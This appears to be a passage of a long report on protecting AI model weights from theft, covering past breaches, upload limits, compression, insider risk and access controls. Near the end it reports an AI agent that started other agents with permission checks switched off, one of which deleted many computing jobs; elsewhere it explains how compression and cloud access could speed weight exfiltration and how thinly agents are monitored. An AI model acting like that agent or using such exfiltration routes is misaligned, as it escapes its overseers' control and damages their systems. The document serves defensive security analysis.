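| CD Projekt Red, 2021 | – | 364 GB in 2021, reportedly | – | – | Thieves locked its computers |
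| Electronic Arts, 2021 | 780 GB | About 750 GB, compressed | "Limited amount" of code | – | Thieves advertised the files |
| Twitch, 2021 | – | 125 GB | – | – | Post on 4chan |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Over 1 TB | About 150 GB | – | A week, according to the thieves | Nvidia found the break-in, but has not said how |
| Samsung, 2022 | About 190 GB | About 190 GB | – | – | Thieves published the files |
| Microsoft, 2022 | – | About 37 GB | – | – | Microsoft was already investigating the account |
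| Insomniac, 2023 | About 1.7 TB | 1.67 TB | – | – | Thieves announced it |
| New York Times, 2024 | – | 270 GB | – | – | Post on 4chan |
| F5, 2025 | – | – | – | At least a year, reportedly | F5 found the intruder, but has not said how |
| Grafana Labs, 2026 | – | – | All its repositories | 43 hours from the first copying | Ransom demand |

No public evidence shows that the volume of outgoing data alerted the victim in any of these cases before the thieves revealed themselves. It may have alerted Nvidia or F5, since neither company has explained what it noticed. Something else alerted Microsoft, NXP, Sony, CD Projekt Red and Grafana.

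For the other five companies, the public record shows only when outsiders found out, and some of the companies may have known earlier. In the remaining seven cases, we know who noticed first, and the volume of outgoing data could have alerted them in at most two.

Companies rarely announce the uploads they stop, so we can't work out from twelve successful thefts how often alarms for large uploads work. The thefts do show that companies with plenty of money for security can lose hundreds of gigabytes before anyone acts. Monitoring did catch thieves at TSMC and Coinbase, but it seems to have detected them by which records they were opening, not by how much data was leaving.

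### A long intrusion at F5

F5, an American company, makes equipment called BIG-IP that distributes and filters the traffic reaching other organisations' servers. In October 2025 it disclosed that an intruder working for a state had gained long-term access to its systems and downloaded files. F5 had discovered the intrusion on 9 August, and the US Justice Department had allowed it to delay the announcement. Bloomberg reported that the hackers were linked to China and had had access for at least a year.

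The files included some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. Some of the files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 said it had found no sign that the intruder had altered its software. It did not say how much data the intruder had taken.

The theft could have been serious without being large. A description of an unfixed flaw may take up a few kilobytes, and source code is only text. If the intruder took 1 GB over a year (an invented figure), that would average less than 3 MB a day, which is about the size of one phone photo and too little to set off any reasonable alarm based on volume.

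The thieves also had no reason to reveal themselves, because a state that wants to exploit flaws in BIG-IP gains more the longer F5 is unaware of the theft.

### Why volume was a weak signal

Film and game studios move large files all the time, which makes a theft hard to spot. As an invented example, suppose a studio normally sends out 5 TB a day, and the total varies by 500 GB from one day to the next. A thief who copies 220 GB over three weeks adds about 10 GB a day, or 0.2% of the usual traffic. An alarm sensitive enough to detect that would also go off on most ordinary days, and staff would soon ignore it. Any company whose normal traffic is large and irregular has the same problem.

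Thieves could also profit from a small part of the data they reached, such as executives' mailboxes at Sony or signing keys at MSI. Slowing such a transfer reduces the loss but rarely prevents it.

### Why weights might be different

Weights are nearly useless in pieces, so a limit that stops a thief from taking more than half of the file could prevent almost all of the harm. RAND expected the size of weights to make them easier to protect. It listed physical limits on bandwidth among the measures needed against the most capable attackers, and thought such measures might take around five years to develop and install.

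Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He suggested that a developer might be able to cap the total data that ever leaves a model's servers at less than the size of the model. An intruder could then control every computer inside and still be unable to send the weights out.

This works only if the model's legitimate output is small. Greenblatt argues that it might be, starting from the cost of training. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, a developer that wants the most capable model for its training budget uses about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. If customers were going to run vastly more tokens than that through the model, it would have been worth spending more to train a better one. The number of tokens a leading model produces should therefore be within a few factors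 of ten of its number of parameters. Most of the tokens a model processes are also input, which doesn't need to leave the data centre.

The developer can then compress the answers by running the same weak model, one whose theft would not matter, both inside and outside the protected servers. The weak model predicts each next token, so the protected servers have to send only enough information to correct its predictions. Words that it predicts correctly take almost no data to send.

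Greenblatt tried this on a hypothetical GPT-6 of 100 TB that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 8 × 10^14 tokens in total. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the model. But in a small experiment by his colleague Fabien Roger, answers compressed to somewhat less than 1 bit per token, and Greenblatt doubted that the method would reach 0.1 bits without further work. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the model, and the cap would no longer protect it.

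Greenblatt thought the strong version of his proposal, in which thieves would have to break into the building, had about a 25% chance of working at a relatively low cost. He gave a 60% chance that compressing and limiting output would at least be a useful line of defence. He said that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post, so these estimates are informed guesses.

### What developers have introduced

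Anthropic introduced the first publicly described limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "egress bandwidth controls" that restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. They were among more than 100 security controls the company had added. Anthropic called them "preliminary" and more experimental than the other controls it highlighted, most of which followed established practice.

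The limits were not yet meant to make theft impossible. Anthropic expected that, over time, even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed. Setting a limit had also forced staff to find out which data was leaving and why, which helped them detect intruders. That benefit doesn't depend on how low the limit is.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described its upload limits as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, and a later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview used the same description. The limits were still among ten listed controls in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that month's report. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot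 tell whether the upload limits have important exceptions.

OpenAI has published less about capping outgoing data. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person among its protections for unreleased weights. In August 2026 the company also described stricter measures for developing its Astra model, including restricted network access and better encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Restricted network access could include a cap on outgoing data, but it could also just mean that fewer computers can connect.

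No developer seems to have published how fast its limit lets data leave, or the result of a test in which someone tried to get a large file past it. Developers have good reasons to keep the details from thieves, but they could still let outside testers publish a simple result, such as whether the testers moved a dummy file the size of the weights before the security team stopped them.

### How much does a model send out?

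Greenblatt's cap has to be higher than the model's normal output. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB. If so, a cap equal to normal output would delay a thief by about a day.

The estimate is rough, and a footnote behind it contains a mistake. It starts from about 1 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and gives their size as 500 GB at two bytes per token. The correct size is 2 TB, so the same steps would give about 4 TB a day for OpenAI. The estimate also assumes that half of the tokens are output. A commenter put the share at about a tenth, which would lower the corrected result to 0.8 TB.

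The same commenter thought that each data centre might send out 1 to 10 TB of text a day and that a leading model's weights might take up 1 to 10 TB. On those figures, a day's output is still roughly as large as the weights. The estimates are also based on usage in 2025, and usage has probably grown a lot since then.

A cap on a model's lifetime output is hard to set below the size of its weights if the model has many users. A model that sends out 1 TB a day for six months produces about 180 TB, or 90 times the size of a 2 TB file. Rinberg and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their size with small models adapted to different subjects. At that rate, the six months of text would still be 16 TB, eight times the size of the weights. For now, a developer with many customers can realistically limit only how fast data leaves.

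Rinberg and colleagues estimate that compressing answers to 9% of their size would let a developer lower its limit on outgoing data enough to delay a thief for about 10 days instead of one. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible might extend the delay to 20 days for mathematics and code, but customers would no longer receive the exact original text.

The post's most ambitious method sends only ten bits per answer. A small model outside the limit drafts an answer, and the large model inside replies yes or no to ten questions about it. The large model can generate the small model's questions itself, so only the replies have to leave. If this always worked, a thief would need about 250 days. But it closed only 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones, and the post says it isn't ready for real use.

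Pictures and sound are harder to fit under a limit because they take up far more space than text. A developer whose model generates video might need a limit so high that it barely protects the weights. The developer could serve video from a separate model on separate servers and keep the limit low around the model it most wants to protect.

#### Checking what the data looks like

A developer could also set a small daily allowance for outgoing data that doesn't look like ordinary text. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) proposed using a language model to identify this data. With an allowance of 1 GB a day, 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to leave, and with 100 MB a day, 20,000 days.

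The filter could make many mistakes and still work, since 100 MB is a lot of text to flag wrongly. But the low limit now depends on a program judging content correctly, and an intruder may be able to deceive that program or switch it off. A cable that is physically too slow is much harder to tamper with.

### How quickly would the developer have to notice?

A speed limit protects the weights only if the developer finds and removes the intruder before the transfer finishes. To show how low the limit would have to be, the next table gives the slowest speed at which 2 TB would have got out before each earlier theft or intrusion was discovered.

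| Theft | Time before discovery | Speed at which 2 TB would just have left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grafana Labs | 43 hours | 103 Mbit/s |
| Sony Pictures | 59 days | 3.1 Mbit/s |
| F5 | One year | 0.5 Mbit/s |
| NXP | Two years | 0.25 Mbit/s |

Sending customers 1 TB of text a day takes about 93 Mbit/s. Limiting outgoing data to that rate would only just have prevented the theft of the weights if the developer had noticed as quickly as Grafana did. The limit would have been far too high if the developer had been as slow to notice as the companies in the other three cases. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size would allow a limit of 9.3 Mbit/s, which is still three times too high for a company as slow to notice as Sony.

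The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the thief can use the whole connection. As a commenter on the post by Rinberg and colleagues pointed out, someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. If an intruder could use only a tenth of the capacity without customers complaining, 2 TB would take about 20 days at the higher limit and 200 days at the lower one. Even 200 days, though much longer than the Sony theft took, is shorter than the intrusions at F5 and NXP.

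In practice, limits must also leave spare capacity for busy hours, which an intruder could use when demand is low. The developer can reduce this problem by capping the total sent each day as well as the speed.

Greenblatt suggested another way to use the delay. The developer could reshuffle the neural network's internal units every so often, which doesn't change the network's answers if done consistently. Parts of the file that a thief copied before and after a reshuffle would then not fit together without extra work. This would make a slow theft harder, but it wouldn't hinder one that finishes between two reshuffles.

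Limits are most useful when combined with good monitoring. A day's delay helps a company that finds intruders within an hour much more than one that takes two months. Limits can also make monitoring easier, because the security team has many more chances to notice a transfer that takes weeks.

### Smaller and compressed models

Size gives much less protection to small models. Developers often train a cheaper model for everyday use, and customers may generate far more text with it than with the best one. Greenblatt expected his proposal to work less well for such models, though their theft also matters less.

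Size gives almost no protection to the small add-ons that adapt a public model to a company's own work. Rinberg and colleagues considered a 100 MB add-on in an office that normally sends out 1 GB a day. At that rate, a thief could send out the file in 2.4 hours.

A thief may also be able to shrink a large model. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024), reported that compression designed for theft could make a language model up to 16 times smaller with little loss of quality. They estimated that this could cut the time needed to steal it from months to days. A later paper by Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) gives the same conclusion in its title, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

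The reduction may be smaller if the developer already stores its weights compactly, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3. Still, the Miqu leak showed that people will use a model at a third of its full size. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing rather than the file it stores. If a thief could shrink 2 TB to a sixteenth of its size, the 200 days above would fall to 12 or 13.

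Greenblatt treated compression as a constant factor, which is reasonable for a limit with a large margin. Compression is a bigger problem for the limits that seem practical today, which may delay a theft by only days or weeks.

### Copies outside the limit

An upload limit protects only the copies behind it. A thief could avoid a data centre's limit by taking a copy that a researcher had forgotten on an ordinary server. Partly for this reason, RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems.

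Anthropic says it uses technical controls to stop anyone writing weights to storage outside its protected area. But it also offers its main models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post about the company's safety policy, argued that weights can be no more secure than the companies whose computers hold them.

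In 2025, Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent security controls. This reduces the risk of theft, but the risk still depends on how well other companies follow the rules. It may also be growing. According to rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company expected its systems to become harder to defend as it adds computers from providers with uneven security.

A limit on outgoing data also doesn't stop an intruder from using the model on the developer's servers. The intruder could ask it dangerous questions and send out only the answers. Greenblatt considered this less bad than losing the weights, because the developer can end it by removing the intruder, but he still thought it could cause huge problems.

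### Carrying the weights out of the building

A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a storage device. Two terabytes fit on a drive about the size of a stick of chewing gum, so file size is hardly an obstacle for a thief who can get into the right room.

Greenblatt proposed a data centre with one entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups that watch each other. Several independent devices would measure what passes through the outgoing cable. This would be expensive, but the building might need few visits once it is running. He thought that forcing thieves to attack the building would be "a big win" even if some could still succeed. Someone carrying a drive past guards can be arrested, whereas a hacker abroad can try many times at little risk.

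Anthropic is moving towards stronger isolation, though not quickly. It saw its upload limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

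The company did not focus on comparable physical security for the prototypes because it prioritised other work. In October it added the physical security of its data centres to a list of improvements, most of which it aims to complete by July 2027.

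## Can a file be protected when many people must work with it?

A company can protect a file that many people work with if most of them never need a copy. Some need only what the file produces, as a customer needs a chatbot's answers. Others need to examine or change the file, but can do so through a system the owner controls. A few need a copy on a machine where they can do anything with it.

| Group | What the work usually requires |
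| --- | --- |
| Film editors and effects artists | A copy, though often an unfinished or low-quality one |
| Game developers | A copy of much of the project |
| Chip engineers | Work through a controlled system, but the factory needs a copy |
| Windows licensees | Reading the code, or a copy if they build it into a product |
| AI researchers | The model's answers or controlled changes, and sometimes direct access to the weights |

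Governments can check Windows code on Microsoft's website, but Mainsoft built the code into its own product and so had a copy to lose.

Controlled systems suit model weights better than chip secrets, which can be short enough to photograph or copy by hand.

People who can only use a model can still misuse it, but the owner can stop them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors who exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key let them use several Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its usual filters against biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had taken any weights. If the contractors had copied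 the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

### How the risk grows with each holder

Nevo's calculation for 50 employees works for a group of any size. Suppose that n people hold a copy of a file, and each has the same probability p of leaking it in a given year, whether on purpose or because a hacker takes over their account. If they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

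1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 holders and a 0.1% chance each, that comes to about 18% a year.

| Holders, at 0.1% a year each | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the true value of p, so the table is better for comparing policies than for predicting leaks. For small groups, cutting the number of holders to a tenth cuts the yearly risk to about a tenth.

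In practice, some people with access are more likely to leak the file than others. Suppose 199 of the 200 people each have a 0.05% chance of leaking it, and one, who reuses passwords and has large debts, has a 10% chance. The average is still about 0.1%, and the total risk is still about 18%. Removing that one person would cut the total risk to under 10%, while removing 100 of the others would cut it only to 14%. A company that shortens its list without looking at who is on it may therefore reduce its risk less than it expects.

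The holders' risks are not independent either, because they use the same login system and help desk and install the same software packages. If the shared login system has a 5% chance of failing in a way that exposes the file, the total risk with 200 ordinary holders rises from 18% to 22%. Cutting the list to 20 people would then leave a risk of about 7%, most of it from the login system. Colleagues can also influence each other, as the lawsuit over Coinbase's support workers alleges. When leaks cluster, the formula can overstate the chance of at least one leak, because it counts one shared risk as several separate ones.

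### Working on weights without holding them

Most uses of weights do not require anyone to read the raw file. RAND therefore advised developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems, authorise fewer people to access them, and harden the programs, or interfaces, through which people use the weights.

Under RAND's SL3, even authorised staff could not read the weights directly on an ordinary computer. They would work with the weights in one of three ways, depending on how much freedom they needed.

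Most people who work with the weights could use functions that the security team had checked. One function might accept text and return the model's answer. Researchers who wanted to train the model further could use two more, one that runs data forward through the network and one that sends error signals back through it. The checks have to be thorough, because even a function that returns a single weight would let a thief copy the whole file by calling it repeatedly.

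Researchers who need to run their own code could use a secure server that releases only a little output. RAND suggested, as an example, a monthly allowance of 1 GB for each of up to 50 accounts. One person would need about 83 years to take out 1 TB that way, but a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND advised developers to assume that a version a tenth of the size would be worth stealing, and the hacker could take that out in two months. Individual allowances are therefore not enough, so RAND also suggested limiting total output to 1% of the file's size per year. For a 1 TB model, 50 people using their full allowances would reach that limit in about six days.

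Engineers doing the most demanding work could use the weights freely in a room with an isolated network, but could not bring storage devices in or out.

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Each new copy would also need approval from several people, including a senior executive. These caps are expert judgements rather than experimental results, but the lowest cap is on copying, the most dangerous permission.

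SL3 also includes background checks for all employees and rescreening every six months for those with access to the weights. RAND cited a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a reason to make reporting easy, but it doesn't show that such behaviour is a good way to identify thieves, because the figure leaves out everyone who behaved oddly and stole nothing.

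### Why code and ideas are harder to contain

A company can make programmers edit source code through a website instead of giving them their own copies, but they will still see the code and remember some of it.

Research ideas are even harder to contain, because a short conversation can give one away. RAND's report on protecting them found that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, someone who stole a year's worth of improvements could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power.

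The report mainly recommends dividing the ideas into compartments so that few people know all of them. At the third of its five levels, each compartment has a codeword and a list of authorised people. At the fourth, separate encryption stops a spy on one team from reading another team's files. At the fifth, nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel restrictions and even live on site.

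This conflicts with how researchers work, since they often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be very costly, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. A developer could reasonably guard its weights more strictly than its ideas, although a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

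### What developers do now

Anthropic has described its controls in the most detail. Under the two-person system it described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the access expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account should therefore be unable to use it to reach the weights.

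In February 2026 Anthropic added that only approved company devices could log in to the systems that hold the weights, and that accounts with special privileges in its cloud systems had to log in again every hour. It also withheld some details of the two-person system from the public.

OpenAI also lists approval by more than one person among its protections, but neither it nor Anthropic seems to have published how many people can reach its weights. The best public figure comes from Nevo, who told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the companies that took security most seriously. They included people who built the models, people who ran the computers, and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network. The figure is more than two years old and isn't tied to any named company. It also doesn't separate people who could copy the file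 from those who could only run programs on it, which is the distinction that matters most.

Two-person approval depends on the second person paying attention. An approver who has seen 500 legitimate requests in a row may only glance at the next one. A developer could test this by occasionally sending a request with a poor reason and seeing whether anyone refuses it.

### Do cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

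In late 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own security standard, ASL-3 (which is separate from RAND's SL3), by running its models in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's data centres. The standard, which Anthropic had reprinted that May, called for the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

The critic argued that a senior executive at one of the cloud companies could order such a team to steal the weights. The team could get to a machine running the model, alter the record of who had been there, and read the weights from the machine's memory. The critic thought this unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth trying within a year at about 6%. But if Anthropic promised to withstand corporate spies, the critic saw no reason for the promise to exclude those with the best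 access.

A senior member of Anthropic's security staff replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including in the cloud, but could not discuss particular partners. Anthropic's published requirements for partners include audit logs, protections against insiders and controls that require approval for access.

Another employee argued that the scenario was outside the standard's scope, because the standard excluded "sophisticated insiders". It defined these as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. Read literally, this definition might cover anyone at a cloud company who could get to the right machines. The critic thought most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100.

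The employee then clarified that the exclusion was meant for people authorised to reach the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners had that authorisation. This made the exclusion much narrower, so Anthropic had to be protected against a cloud technician who could touch the machine but had no authorisation. The employee believed that it was, but the critic still doubted it.

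The remaining disagreement is technical. Amazon says it designed its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and an outside security company found no gaps in that design. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. One possible solution is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. Nevo was enthusiastic about it but warned in 2024 that the only graphics chip then supporting it, Nvidia's H100, was not designed to resist physical attacks.

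Public evidence can't show whether Anthropic broke its standard, because the details of its agreements with partners are secret. But the critic showed that the standard's wording was unclear about a large group of people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the disputed version in February 2026, but the company's risk report that month kept the same definition of a sophisticated insider and still listed corporate spies among the attackers it aimed to stop. Neither the definition nor the list makes clear how to classify cloud companies' staff.

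RAND's SL3 is stricter in some respects. It allows cloud storage only on a network reserved for sensitive data and on machines that no other organisation shares. It also bars outside services from accessing the weights. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said publicly whether its partners meet these conditions. An independent tester could help by trying to read a dummy model from a cloud company's machine, with the company's permission.

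### The cost to research

Access controls slow research down, but there is little public evidence of how much. Two-person approval probably slows it only a little. In a made-up example, if 200 researchers each made two requests a week and did nothing else during a 15-minute wait for each, they would lose 100 hours a week in total. That is the working time of two or three people.

Limits on what researchers can run or take out could hinder their work much more. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research needs full access to the weights, so it would not fit any of the three ways of working in SL3. Nevo said some AI company employees interviewed by RAND had complained about being restricted to approved functions.

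Better tools could remove part of this burden. Nevo gave the example of a researcher who wants a graph of some statistic about the weights. Sending the graph as an image would use up a lot of the output allowance, but the server could send just the numbers, and the researcher's own computer could draw the graph. Once someone builds that tool, every researcher can use it.

Isolation would also keep slowing research. A researcher in an isolated room can't look something up online or quickly show a result to a colleague elsewhere, and may not bother with a speculative experiment that requires going there. Anthropic's prototypes of isolated environments were meant to measure the lost productivity, but its October 2026 update didn't include a figure. Until a developer publishes one, outsiders can't tell whether objections to strict controls reflect a large loss or an inconvenience.

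### AI agents with employees' access

AI agents now write code and run commands with permissions that employees give them. One authorised person can start many agents, so the number of authorised people no longer shows how many people and agents can act on a sensitive system.

An incident in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, summarised by rud.is, shows how this can go wrong. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging or monitoring that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs.

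Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since introduced controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. The public account does not say that the agents could reach model weights. Still, copying a file leaves the original in place, so copying would have been much harder to notice than deletion.

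Anthropic monitors many of its agents. In February, another AI model was checking at least 10% of the code changes and commands that agents produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Software filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read about 20 of the full records. By August, monitoring covered 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models used tools.

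At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)".

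Human review has been a weak check on agents. Anthropic reported in February that most users automatically approved code changes and simple commands. They reviewed other commands with little caution, probably because almost everything they saw was harmless.

Adding each agent to n in the formula above would be misleading, because copies of the same model are far from independent. A malicious instruction that works on one may work on all of them. An agent can't press a physical security key, so the two-person system should stop it from getting access to weights by itself. But the system might not stop an agent that an employee starts after the second person has approved the access.

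But companies can restrict agents more tightly than people. An employee may need broad permissions for a varied job and may object to having every action recorded, but an agent can get a new, narrow set of permissions for each task. For example, an agent that cleans up old computing jobs doesn't need permission to read the weights or delete anyone else's work.
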